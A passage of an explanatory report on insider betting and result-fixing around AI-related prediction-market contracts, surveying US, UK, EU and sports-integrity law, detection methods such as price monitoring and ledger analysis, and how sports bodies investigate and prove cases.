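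One of Van Dyke's lawyers told Judge Margaret Garnett in October that his contracts on Maduro were "gambling, not hedging" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). She seemed sceptical and asked about Venezuela's oil. Prosecutors say the contracts were "inherently economic" and would be swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). Whether they are swaps remains an open question for his trial, which was due to begin on 7 December 2026.

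Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* argues that the government has a weaker case over contracts on Google's "Year in Search", because the list mainly affects Google's own revenue. AI contracts probably fall between the two. A postponed model launch can move several companies' share prices, and a business that has planned products around the model might want to insure against the delay. It is harder to name an economic consequence of which model leads Arena at noon on a particular Saturday. The law may therefore protect leaderboard contracts less well than launch contracts.

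If the contracts are not swaps, prosecutors can still charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception. But confidential information counts as property only in some circumstances. In July 2025 an appeals court in New York threw out the wire fraud conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. He had bought items he knew the company was about to feature on its homepage. According to Sidley, the court held that business information is property only if it has independent economic value to the business, much as a trade secret does.

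A launch date would probably pass that test. A failed safety evaluation might not, especially if the evaluator always intended to publish it for free. Government testers raise a further problem, because lawyers dispute whether a government's secrets are property (Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*). The same New York appeals court ruled in 2022 that a health agency's confidential plans for Medicare payments were not property. Another part of the Commodity Exchange Act bars US federal employees from trading swaps on non-public information from their jobs, but it doesn't mention foreign officials such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute.

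### Foreign platforms and employers who consent

The Act's swap rules apply abroad only to activity with a direct and significant connection to US commerce, or to attempts to evade those rules. This limit would help little for an evaluator in San Francisco who disguises her location to use Polymarket's main platform, because she has acted in the United States. A tester in London who bets on the same platform has a better argument that the rules don't apply. The case of Spagnuolo, an Italian living in Switzerland, may be the first real test of this limit.

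A less obvious gap is that the source of the information can consent to its use. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court reasoned that someone who tells the source of the information that they plan to trade on it does not deceive the source. A lab could therefore let its staff bet on its launches, or bet on them itself, without misappropriating anything. But the evaluator in the example couldn't rely on her own employer's permission, because the secret belonged to the lab.

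Kalshi's own rules would still forbid many of these bets. Jacobs and colleagues quote its rulebook, which bars anyone who can influence an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". They expect prosecutors to bring more fraud cases based on such terms. Judge Garnett also noted that Polymarket's users agree not to bet on inside information. But breaking a website's terms is usually a matter for a civil court, and Van Dyke's lawyers say that nobody had an identifiable financial loss. One of them asked who would receive restitution.

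A betting ban like the FA's avoids nearly all of these disputes, since it doesn't depend on swaps, property or deception.

### Fixing as a crime

In 1921 an Illinois jury acquitted eight Chicago White Sox players accused of deliberately losing the 1919 World Series to help gamblers. The charges were conspiracy to obtain money by false pretences or through a confidence game, so prosecutors had to present a fixed baseball game as a swindle, whereas modern laws forbid fixing games directly.

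The international model is the Council of Europe's Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions, known as the Macolin Convention, which opened for signature in 2014. It defines manipulation as an intentional "arrangement, act or omission" meant to improperly alter a contest's result or course. The purpose must be to remove some or all of the contest's unpredictability and to gain an undue advantage for oneself or others.

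The definition doesn't require a bet, a bribe or even a successful fix. It also covers omissions, so a goalkeeper who chooses not to dive can commit manipulation. Most of this would suit AI evaluations well. An evaluator who leaves out a software tool so that a dangerous model looks harmless has committed an intentional omission, and an on-time launch could be the undue advantage. Only the part about unpredictability would have to change. An AI version should refer to accuracy instead, because people who rely on a safety test want an accurate result, not the uncertainty that spectators want from a contest.

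The convention came into force on 1 September 2019, after Norway, Portugal, Ukraine, Moldova and Switzerland had ratified it. Italy and Greece have since joined, but the United States is not a party. Governments that ratify it must have criminal penalties for manipulation that involves coercion, corruption or fraud. The badminton pairs' deliberate losses in 2012 would fit the definition of manipulation, but a country could leave the punishment to the sport.

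Italy's 1989 offence of sporting fraud comes closest to punishing fixing for its own sake. It applies to anyone who offers a participant a benefit, or commits another fraudulent act, to produce an improper result, and the maximum sentence is six years. Germany added two offences in 2017. One covers fixes linked to betting. The other covers bribes to influence professional contests, whether or not anyone bets, and has a maximum sentence of three years in ordinary cases.

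In Britain, cheating at gambling is a crime under the Gambling Act 2005, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. Cheating can include interference with a game, race or "other event or process to which gambling relates". Three Pakistani cricketers went to prison in 2011 after a spot-fixing case brought partly under this law. The wording isn't limited to sport, so a tester in London who spoiled an AI evaluation to win a bet on it might be guilty of the same offence, although no court has considered such a case.

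US law could apply to her too. Morrison Foerster note that Regulation 180.1 covers deception in connection with a swap even if it doesn't produce an artificial price. Someone who falsifies a score to win an event contract has deceived the people on the other side of it. In both countries, though, the bet makes this an offence, and without one prosecutors would have to rely on other laws.

### False statements about AI safety

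Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from these large developers for each violation.

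SB 53 clearly applies if a large developer learns that its new frontier model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and publishes a report that it can't. It doesn't cover Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena, because a leaderboard rank is not a statement about catastrophic risk. General consumer law might apply to a misleading advertisement based on such a rank.

SB 53 also exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it leaves a large gap. If a tester deliberately puts little effort into elicitation and hides this from her managers, the lab may publish the resulting low score in good faith. The lab has a defence and the tester is not a developer, so neither would pay a penalty under the Act.

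New York's RAISE Act similarly bans false or misleading statements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Federal law could override both state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

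The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for breaching the duty to evaluate the most capable models, or for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a lab that failed to notice a tester's poor work could be fined in Europe even if it had a good defence in California.

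The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes the closest of these regimes to a rule on elicitation. Companies that sign it promise to test their models in a way that minimises the risk of under-elicitation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act.

### Where liability falls

Securities law can punish individuals for false safety results if investors relied on them or were likely to. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made this more relevant. A company that misstates an important fact in its listing documents can owe investors compensation even if the mistake was innocent. Intentional fraud can carry up to 20 years in prison.

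An ordinary tester is harder to hold liable than an executive. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that only the person with final authority over a statement "makes" it, but under a 2019 ruling, others who knowingly help spread a falsehood to investors can still be liable. Prosecutors would also have to show that the false result mattered to investors, which may be difficult for one evaluation among dozens.

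| Law | Conduct it covers | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act | Misappropriation, or deception linked to a swap | Individuals and companies | 10 years in prison |
| US securities fraud law | Intentionally misleading investors | Individuals and companies | 20 years in prison |
| US law on false statements to federal agencies | Knowingly giving an agency a false result | Individuals and companies | 5 years in prison |
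| California's SB 53 | False statements about catastrophic risk | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar false statements | The developer | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Inadequate evaluation, or misleading the Commission | The developer | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| Italy's sporting fraud law | Fixing a sports contest | Individuals | 6 years in prison |

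The state penalties are small for a large lab. In the earlier example of a lenient safety evaluation, Anthropic's shareholders together stood to gain $3.5 billion, which is 3,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, so the European law is in theory a much stronger deterrent. But the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months.

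Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how the law can punish people who falsify a test. The company installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. US law required the tests and made it a crime to mislead the regulator about them. In 2017, Volkswagen engineer James Liang received a prison sentence of 40 months, and manager Oliver Schmidt received one of seven years. An AI tester who knowingly sent false results to a US government body could also face prison, under the general law on false statements to federal agencies. But labs publish most of their safety results in their own reports, and a false claim in one of these reports is not automatically a statement to the government.

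### Conduct that no current law clearly reaches

Some harmful conduct falls outside all of these laws. A lab that tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes the best score has made a true statement. A regulator could call the statement misleading, but would have to show that customers understood the score differently. A lab that bets on its own launch date has not deceived an employer. People who leak secrets to win play money, as in the Manifold case, may break a contract, but they have not traded a swap.

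The most serious gap concerns a tester who weakens a safety evaluation without placing a bet, taking a bribe or lying to a government. Her employer can dismiss her if it finds out, and a lab that hired her as an outsider could sue for breach of contract. But no AI law imposes on testers a duty comparable to the best-efforts clause in baseball's Rule 21.

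## How forbidden bets are found

A betting ban or a fraud law has little effect if nobody notices the bet. Sports bodies, exchanges and researchers look for forbidden bets in four main ways.

| Method | Input | Process | Output | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price monitoring | Odds from many bookmakers | Compare them with the odds a model expects | An alert about a contest | Small bets don't move the odds |
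| Name matching | A list of barred people and a list of customers | Look for people on both | A blocked or reported customer | Bets through someone else's account |
| Screening at the exchange | What customers state about their jobs | Compare the employer with the subject of the contract | A refused trade | Customers can lie |
| Blockchain analysis | Every trade on a public ledger | Search for large, well-timed, winning bets | A list of suspicious accounts | Nobody knows who owns the accounts |

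### Unusual prices

Sportradar, a sports data company, runs one of the largest monitoring systems. It also operates the Betting Fraud Detection System for UEFA, European football's governing body. That system covers about 32,000 matches a year.

The software first models what the odds on a match should be, given the teams' strength and recent form. If it gives the home team a 50 percent chance, a winning one-dollar bet should return 1 / 0.50 = $2.00, before the bookmaker's margin. If bookmakers cut the return to $1.50 an hour before kick-off, they are treating the chance as 1 / 1.50 ≈ 67 percent. The gap sets off an alert, and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as an injured goalkeeper. If there isn't one, the analyst reports the match to the sports body.

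When a member of the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), a group of licensed bookmakers, sees an unusual bet, the association asks the other members whether they have seen anything similar. Bookmakers know who their customers are, so this method can help identify the bettor as well as the match.

In 2024 Sportradar flagged 1,108 of more than 850,000 matches as suspicious, or about one in 770. The IBIA reported 219 alerts that year. Most such alerts never lead to a published charge.

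Price monitoring would be harder to apply to AI contracts. A model of football betting can learn from many thousands of earlier matches, but a lab launches only a few major AI models a year. If Polymarket's Google contract rose from 30 to 55 cents in an hour, a reviewer would need to know whether somebody had just spotted an unfamiliar model on Arena or found a draft announcement online. The reviewer could compare Kalshi's prices, but Kalshi's contracts name models instead of companies, so prices on the two exchanges can differ for legitimate reasons.

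Market size also affects how well price movements reveal forbidden bets. Tucupita Marcano's 387 baseball bets were far too small to move the odds on major league games. Single-day AI contracts trade so little that an ordinary bet of a few hundred dollars could move the price and set off a false alarm. The one for 20 June 2026 drew only $8,000 of trading in total.

### Staff lists and betting accounts

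A prohibited-bettor list names people who may not place certain bets, and betting operators check their customers against it. The check doesn't depend on the size of the bet. IC360's page *Prohibited Bettor Solution* describes ProhiBet, a service that lets sports bodies and betting operators compare such lists through encrypted transfers. IC360 counts 34 jurisdictions with rules on prohibited bettors. The page gives no error rate, so it is hard to tell how many barred people the service misses or how many customers it blocks by mistake.

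In the best-known comparison of this kind, announced in October 2025, the Turkish Football Federation checked its 571 active professional referees against five years of betting records from state authorities. It found that 371 had betting accounts and 152 had placed bets. Ten had placed more than 10,000 bets each, and one had placed 18,227, while some had bet only once. The federation suspended 149 referees for 8 to 12 months.

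In November it then sent 1,024 players to its disciplinary board, including 27 from the top division, and soon suspended 102 players from the top two divisions for 45 days to 12 months. One of them, a Galatasaray defender suspended for 45 days, said his bet was about five years old and did not involve his own team.

The Turkish figures suggest that betting can be widespread among a sport's officials without its federation knowing. Having an account is poor evidence of betting, since 219 of the 371 referees with accounts had not actively bet. The federation could tell the difference because it had access to official records. An AI lab has no right to see its employees' betting accounts, and even official records would leave out bets placed with illegal bookmakers or through a friend. Jontay Porter used another person's account, so a search for his name would not have found those bets.

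### Kalshi's checks before a trade

Kalshi has used lists of this kind since March 2026. Leagues send IC360 the names of athletes, coaches, referees and other staff, down to equipment managers and student assistants, according to Kalshi's *Who is Screened or Blocked from Trading?* IC360 checks customers against these names when they sign up, and Kalshi blocks anyone who matches from trading contracts on their own sport and league.

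Kalshi had always banned these trades, but it used to have to investigate them after they happened. In its announcement of the new blocks, Kalshi conceded that "no screening system is perfect" and added a button to its market pages for reporting suspicious trades. IC360 also sends the exchange daily alerts about sports markets, including data from other platforms, so Kalshi combines name matching with price monitoring.

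No league supplies a list of AI insiders, and the closest thing Kalshi has is a form that asks customers to name their employer. On 9 June 2026, Kalshi announced that customers would have to complete it before trading contracts with a high risk of insider trading. It identifies these contracts with a risk score based on six factors, including the potential for insider trading and national security sensitivity. Miami Herald's *Kalshi imposes stark new rule for certain traders* (2026) reports that contracts on corporate performance are among the most likely to require the form. In Kalshi's example, a Google employee who tried to trade a Google-related contract would face automatic restrictions.

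Kalshi doesn't verify the employer a user names unless it opens a formal investigation. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company would use the information only if it saw suspicious activity, but also quoted its promise to screen out presumptive insiders "before a trade is ever placed". These statements are hard to reconcile, but perhaps Kalshi blocks people who truthfully name a relevant employer and looks for liars only when a trade seems suspicious. The form would then stop a careless or honest employee, but a determined one could enter something else.

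The form also works poorly for some AI insiders. A freelance tester may truthfully call herself self-employed, and a mathematician who wrote questions for a benchmark would list his university as his employer. A Google employee who wants to bet against a Claude model would name the right employer, but Kalshi could stop her only if it treated the contract as Google-related.

Kalshi opened over 150 investigations into possible insider trading between January and March 2026, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1* (2026). It also stopped more than 100 suspect trades and referred at least 20 cases to the authorities. The Miami Herald reports that Kalshi took five disciplinary actions. If all the referrals came from that quarter's investigations, about one investigation in eight led to a referral and one in 30 to disciplinary action. These figures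 predate the employer form and don't show how many cases concerned AI or how many insiders traded undetected.

### The CFTC's rule on trader identity

Federal rules will soon extend the employer question to far more traders. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on data about fully collateralized event contracts, in which traders put up in advance the most they can lose. Gayed (2026) explains in an investment newsletter, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, that exchanges will have to send the agency customer files by 9 a.m. each day. The files must include each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer, and identify anyone who guarantees the account or has at least a 10 percent financial interest in it.

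Previously, exchanges had to supply data identifying a trader only if they already kept it. That was less of a problem when most people traded through brokers, who had their own reporting duties. Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* quotes the CFTC's view that the information is "necessary to detect insider trading and prevent wash trading". It should also help the agency follow one person across several exchanges. For example, an evaluator who splits her bet between Kalshi and Polymarket's separate US exchange might look unremarkable on each.

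With these files, the CFTC could make its own version of the Turkish comparison by searching for everyone who named a certain lab as their employer and looking at their trades on AI contracts. The 10 percent rule could also expose an engineer who pays for half the bets in a friend's account, but only if the friend discloses it.

The new reporting regime starts on 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). Exchanges have 12 months from the rule's official publication to prepare the identity files, which puts that deadline at about the end of November 2027.

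The rule applies to exchanges that the CFTC regulates, and Polymarket's main platform isn't one of them. Michele Spagnuolo's alleged bets and the suspicious bets on OpenAI's launches were on Polymarket and predate these files. Similar bets on its main platform would not appear in the files even after 2027.

### Searching Polymarket's ledger

Polymarket's public ledger does allow outsiders to look for suspicious patterns there. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 accounts from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of an account and a market on five signals:

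- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the trader's own usual bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

The 210,718 flagged combinations won 69.9 percent of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and earned an estimated $143 million in unusual profits. In one case, an account called Magamyman began betting on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke and made about $553,000.

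The study is good evidence that some people on Polymarket trade on better information than others, but much weaker evidence of how many are insiders. Profit is one of the five signals, so the screen favours winning bets, which probably explains part of the high win rate. The estimated profit averages only about $680 per combination, which suggests that the flagged group contains a few large wins like Magamyman's and many small ones.

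In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* (2026), Mitts said that people who built detailed models of the 2024 US election would also count as informed traders. They did their own research and cheated nobody. Mitts and Ofir call $143 million a lower bound because they left out sales and positions under $500, and because careful traders can avoid detection. But the profits from insider trading could still be less than that if enough of the flagged traders were just good forecasters.

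Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a different method to separate skill from luck among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the method. For each account, the researchers kept the events, sizes, prices and times of its trades but randomized which side it took, 10,000 times. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95 percent of the random versions. About 3 percent of accounts passed. When they repeated the test on different events, 44 percent of the skilled accounts passed again, compared with about 10 percent in studies of mutual fund managers.

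This test requires an account to have traded on at least ten events, so it would miss the account that bet on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI and never bet again. Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate check for such accounts, which flagged 1,950 recently created accounts that made a large profit on a single event and then became inactive. One had made exactly the profit that prosecutors attribute to Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier charged over the Maduro bets. The check can therefore find a real suspect, but nobody has published how many of the other accounts belong to innocent people.

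The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) used a simpler test. It searched all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 for "longshot" bets, in which one account spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 it found, 14 percent won, but in markets on military and defence, 52 percent did.

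At fair prices, no more than about 35 percent of these bets should win, so 52 percent is very high. But the winners may not all have been insiders. The group points out that longshots also did well in 2024 because the market underestimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the election. Many of the military bets may also depend on the same few events, since a single air strike can make dozens of them win at once. Fast traders watch the ledger and copy anyone who seems to know something, so a search that finds an insider may also find several people who only copied the bet.

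The group considers the risk highest when a few people inside an institution decide the outcome. A model launch or a decision to pause training fits that description quite well, although the report's main findings concern politics and war.

### The information leakage score

Another approach looks for leaks in the price of a contract instead of suspicious accounts. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines an information leakage score as

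score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

Suppose a contract on a model launch opens at 20 cents, rises to 60 cents just before the announcement and then pays a dollar. The score is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1.00 − 0.20) = 0.5, so half of the price rise came before the news. A high score might mean an insider traded, but good public forecasts or an open rumour would also raise the score.

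The score can also miss leaks in contracts with a deadline, which most of the known insider cases involve. If a contract on a launch by 31 December opens at 60 cents and nothing happens for weeks, the price will naturally fall. Suppose it is down to 10 cents on 28 December, when an insider's purchases push it up to 20. The company launches the model the next day, and the contract pays a dollar. The score is (0.20 − 0.60) / (1.00 − 0.60) = −1, which hides the leak completely. Nechepurenko developed a correction that compares the price with what it should have been by that date, but this requires a good estimate of how likely the event was to happen each day.

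The score has performed poorly at scale. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to apply the deadline version to 12,708 Polymarket contracts on military, corporate and regulatory events. The score could be calculated for only 88, and only 12 of those results held up when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. Of 32 contracts in documented cases of suspected insider trading, the method could score just one, on the approval of a Bitcoin investment fund, and gave it 0.012, or almost no leakage.

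Vague wording ruled out 14 of the 32, because it was unclear exactly when a "strike" or "custody" had begun. A model launch usually has a clear time, so the score might work better for launch contracts. It would be harder to apply to contracts on Arena rank, since users can see votes move the rank gradually. For now, searches for suspicious accounts are more useful, and investigators can use the score to decide which contracts to examine more closely.

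### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when insiders are rare. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 accounts trading a contract belong to insiders, and a test catches 90 percent of those accounts but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 18 insider accounts and about 100 others.

- Insiders flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Other traders flagged: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

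The test flags about 118 accounts, but only 18 of them, about 15 percent, belong to insiders. If there were 2 insiders instead of 20, that share would fall below 2 percent. An error rate of 1 percent across the 1.72 million accounts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied would put about 17,000 innocent people on the list.

Comparing the 118 accounts with a second source of information, such as a list of AI insiders, can rule out most of the innocent ones. If 80 percent of the guilty traders used their own names and 1 percent of the innocent traders work at a lab, about 14 guilty accounts and 1 innocent account would match the list. More innocent accounts might match in practice, because AI researchers may be unusually good at predicting AI events from public facts, which would make their accounts look suspicious.

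A betting ban avoids that difficulty, because correctly matching the account holder to the list is enough to show a breach, even if the employee was just a good forecaster.

False alarms are also less of a problem in small markets. The leaderboard contract for 20 June 2026 had 105 traders, so the same test would wrongly flag about one of them. An exchange that knows its customers' identities could check all 105 against a list. Doing this for every contract would be impractical at Kalshi, which had $98 billion of trading in October 2026 according to Gayed, but an exchange could automate the check for the small number of AI contracts.

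### A staff list for AI labs

An AI version of ProhiBet would need someone to keep the list of people barred from betting. Labs would be reluctant to give competitors a complete list of their employees and contractors. An intermediary could hold the names, as IC360 does for the sports leagues, but it should not belong to a lab or an exchange. Labs, evaluation organisations, benchmark makers and leaderboard operators would each send it their own list and update it whenever someone joined or left. People who left would stay on the list until their betting ban ended.

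Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange would be the obvious exchanges to check the list. Kalshi could start voluntarily, since it already has a system for blocking athletes. A rule from the CFTC would be better in the long run, because otherwise insiders could move to whichever regulated exchange didn't check. The exchanges would need to apply the list to every contract covered by the betting ban, whichever company the contract names. This would solve the problem of the Google employee who bets against Claude, and of the freelancer who calls herself self-employed.

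The list would be sensitive because a foreign intelligence service could use it to find people with access to unreleased models, and recruiters would want it too. The safest design lets the exchange check whether its own customers are on the list and reveals nothing about anyone else.

One common technique is hashing, which turns a person's name and date of birth into a code that is hard to convert back. The exchange does the same for its customers, and the intermediary looks for codes that appear on both lists. Hashing alone offers little protection. Someone who suspects that a person works at a lab could calculate the codes for that name with every birth date in the last 80 years. An ordinary computer can work through all 29,000 or so in well under a second. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Another option is private set intersection, a cryptographic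 method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without seeing the rest.

The system should also limit what employers learn. An exchange that blocks a researcher from trading an AI contract does not need to tell her lab that she bets on tennis. It might not even need to report her first attempt to trade the AI contract, because the block prevented the offence. Reporting her would make more sense if she tried again through another account. People who share a name and date of birth with someone on the list would need a quick way to prove they are not that person.

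### Baseball's agreement with the CFTC

A list can stop a trade, but investigators who find a suspicious trade also need to know what was happening inside the organisation at the time. Major League Baseball and the CFTC have an arrangement to share this kind of information. Free Writings & Perspectives, a legal blog, calls it the first formal agreement between a federal market regulator and a major professional sports league.

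The CFTC and the league have appointed representatives who meet regularly to exchange information on baseball and the related prediction markets. The CFTC may use the league's information only to carry out its legal responsibilities, and the league may use the CFTC's information only to protect the integrity of baseball and public confidence in it. The agreement isn't legally binding, so either side could presumably withhold information it finds awkward.

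A similar agreement with an AI lab could work well for suspicious trades before a launch. The CFTC would tell the lab when the trades took place, and the lab would tell the CFTC when it chose the launch date and who had access to it. If the trades came before that decision, a leak would be less likely. Investigators could start with the people at a 12-person meeting if the trades came an hour after it. A clause like baseball's would limit how the agency could use the lab's secrets.

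The AI industry has no league to sign for it, so the CFTC would need separate agreements with each lab, Arena's operator and the larger outside evaluators. Labs may be less forthcoming than baseball if the trades suggest that somebody altered a safety result in the lab's favour. For those cases, the CFTC would need a contact at the outside evaluator as well as at the lab.

### Anonymous accounts, relatives and foreign platforms

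Polymarket's main platform remains the largest gap, because an account there may have no name to check against a staff list. Investigators can sometimes trace the money to a cryptocurrency exchange that has the customer's identity on record. Mitts said that Van Dyke was easy to trace because he had used a personal email address. Mitts considers that case an exception and thinks most informed trading is very difficult or impossible to detect.

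Careful traders can also disguise their success. ForkLog reports on nine Polymarket accounts that made more than $2.4 million, almost entirely from bets on US military operations, and won 98 percent of the time. The owners also placed small losing bets, apparently to attract less attention. The head of Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis company, said there was no evidence that the owners were American or in the military. An AI insider who did the same with smaller sums would be even harder to find.

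Bets by relatives are hard to catch even on a regulated exchange. Kalshi forbids trading for another person, and in one of its examples a soldier's spouse may not trade on a secret operation that the soldier has mentioned at home. But to catch the spouse, the exchange would have to know about the marriage. A lab could ask employees to add consenting members of their household to the list. A brother in another city or an old friend from university could still bet unnoticed, and adding everyone an employee might talk to would be intrusive and impossible.

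Mitts and Ofir propose requiring any platform that offers contracts to people in the United States to register, monitor trading and report on it, wherever the platform is based. They acknowledge that this would work only for operators that cooperate or that US authorities can reach. A tester in London who uses a platform in a third country might not be covered.

When an exchange doesn't know who its customers are, the employer often has better evidence, such as records of who opened which file. Mitts considers employee compliance the most effective way to deal with insider trading on prediction markets. That seems right for AI labs, at least for trades on the main Polymarket platform, but it leaves much of the search for forbidden bets to the companies whose staff may have placed them.

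## How a case is investigated and proved

A suspicious bet rarely proves anything by itself. A sport's integrity unit, the body that investigates betting and manipulation, still has to find out who placed the bet, what the player knew and whether he changed how he played. It has no police powers, so it relies on powers that players grant it by contract.

### A tennis case from start to finish

The 2026 rulebook of the ITIA, the tennis integrity agency, sets out one of the most detailed procedures. Suppose bookmakers report that several new accounts have bet on a player to lose the first set.

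The player may have broken a rule before investigators contact him, because failing to report corruption is an offence of its own. If a stranger asked him to lose the set, he had to tell the ITIA as soon as possible, even if he refused and the stranger offered no money. He must also report anyone he knows or suspects to be corrupt.

The agency can require the player to attend a recorded interview, and he may bring a lawyer. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and needs the material, it can demand his phone, bank statements, cryptocurrency records and access to his social media accounts. It can demand the same from his coach. By entering a tournament, the player has waived any right, under any country's law, to withhold this information or delay handing it over.

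A player who refuses a demand risks a provisional suspension before anyone has ruled on the case. Tennis Now's *Trio Provisionally Suspended on Corruption Charges* reports that the ITIA suspended Mark Kaufman, a 20-year-old player, on 24 December 2025 for failing to comply with one. The agency can also suspend a player who has probably committed a serious offence, if letting him play would do more harm than the suspension would do him. A suspended player has ten business days to appeal.

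If the ITIA sees a realistic prospect of proving a serious offence, it can bring charges before an anti-corruption hearing officer. A supervisory board appoints these officers for two-year terms, so the investigators don't choose who hears the case. The hearing normally begins within 90 days of the player's request for one. Both sides exchange their evidence beforehand and can cross-examine witnesses.

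Either side can then appeal within 20 business days to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. The penalty stays in force during the appeal unless CAS orders otherwise. Under the rulebook, the CAS decision is final, although Switzerland's supreme court can set it aside on narrow, mostly procedural grounds.

The agency pays for the first hearing, but players pay for their own lawyers. A player who accepts the proposed penalty within ten business days has it reduced by 25 percent. This saves time, but it could also persuade an innocent player with little money to accept a short ban.

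### How sure a panel has to be

Sports panels do not need the degree of certainty that a criminal court does.

| Standard of proof | Where it applies | What the panel must conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | Tennis, English football, the Olympic code | The offence is more likely than not |
| Comfortable satisfaction | Many CAS cases, including UEFA match-fixing cases | More than a bare probability, with stronger evidence for graver charges |
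| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal courts | No reasonable doubt of guilt remains |

Suppose a panel hears ten cases, each with a 60 percent chance that the player is guilty. It would find against all ten players on the balance of probabilities, and about four of them would be innocent. A criminal court would acquit all ten, including about six who were guilty. The comfortable satisfaction standard lies between these two standards and has no agreed percentage.

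The usual defence of the lower standards is that a sports body can't search homes, compel strangers to testify or send anyone to prison. The point about prison is weaker when the penalty is a lifetime ban.

### Skënderbeu and the betting data

Betting data was major evidence against KS Skënderbeu, an Albanian football club. UEFA's Betting Fraud Detection System had flagged more than 50 of the club's matches. UEFA excluded the club from European competition for one season in 2016, and in 2018 it imposed a ten-year exclusion and a fine of €1 million. CAS upheld both decisions. Football Legal's *KS Skënderbeu Case* (2020) reports that the Swiss supreme court rejected the club's challenge in March 2020 because it could not prove that CAS had violated the club's procedural rights.

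The system's reports cover play on the pitch as well as unusual odds. In the 2016 case, the CAS panel treated the reports as valuable evidence, particularly when other evidence supported them, but it did not consider a movement in the odds enough on its own. The large number of matches also made coincidence hard to believe.

UEFA's rule on excluding clubs also helped. It required proof only that the club had been directly or indirectly involved in fixing, so UEFA didn't have to prove which player had agreed to do what.

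### Why the case against Paquetá failed

When the Football Association charged Lucas Paquetá, a Brazilian midfielder at West Ham United, it had to prove his intent. It alleged that he deliberately got himself booked in four Premier League matches in 2022 and 2023 so that other people could win bets. He faced a possible life ban, according to City AM's *‘The correct decision’*. The FA counted 253 bettors and said 27 of them had links to him. Together the 253 staked £46,759 and made a profit of £166,945, the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported.

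A three-member independent panel, the FA's Independent Regulatory Commission, cleared Paquetá of spot-fixing in July 2025 and gave its reasoning in *Decision and Written Reasons of the Independent Regulatory Commission*. The FA had no direct evidence that Paquetá had discussed fixing or betting with any of the bettors. In several earlier football cases, such evidence had come from a phone.

The circumstantial evidence weakened during the 20-day hearing. The FA's betting investigator had described the bets as "hugely orchestrated", but the FA's own barrister eventually disagreed with him. The FA's phone expert came to accept the opposing expert's view of the messages missing from Paquetá's phones.

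The FA's match analysts compared Paquetá's yellow cards with a set of 16 suspicious ones, but four of those were his own. They also knew about the bets when they rated his play. Witnesses for Paquetá said that this had biased the ratings, and that he had made similar tackles in matches the analysts considered normal. Mark Clattenburg, a former Premier League referee, testified that a player who wanted a yellow card would usually kick the ball away, because a bad tackle doesn't always earn one.

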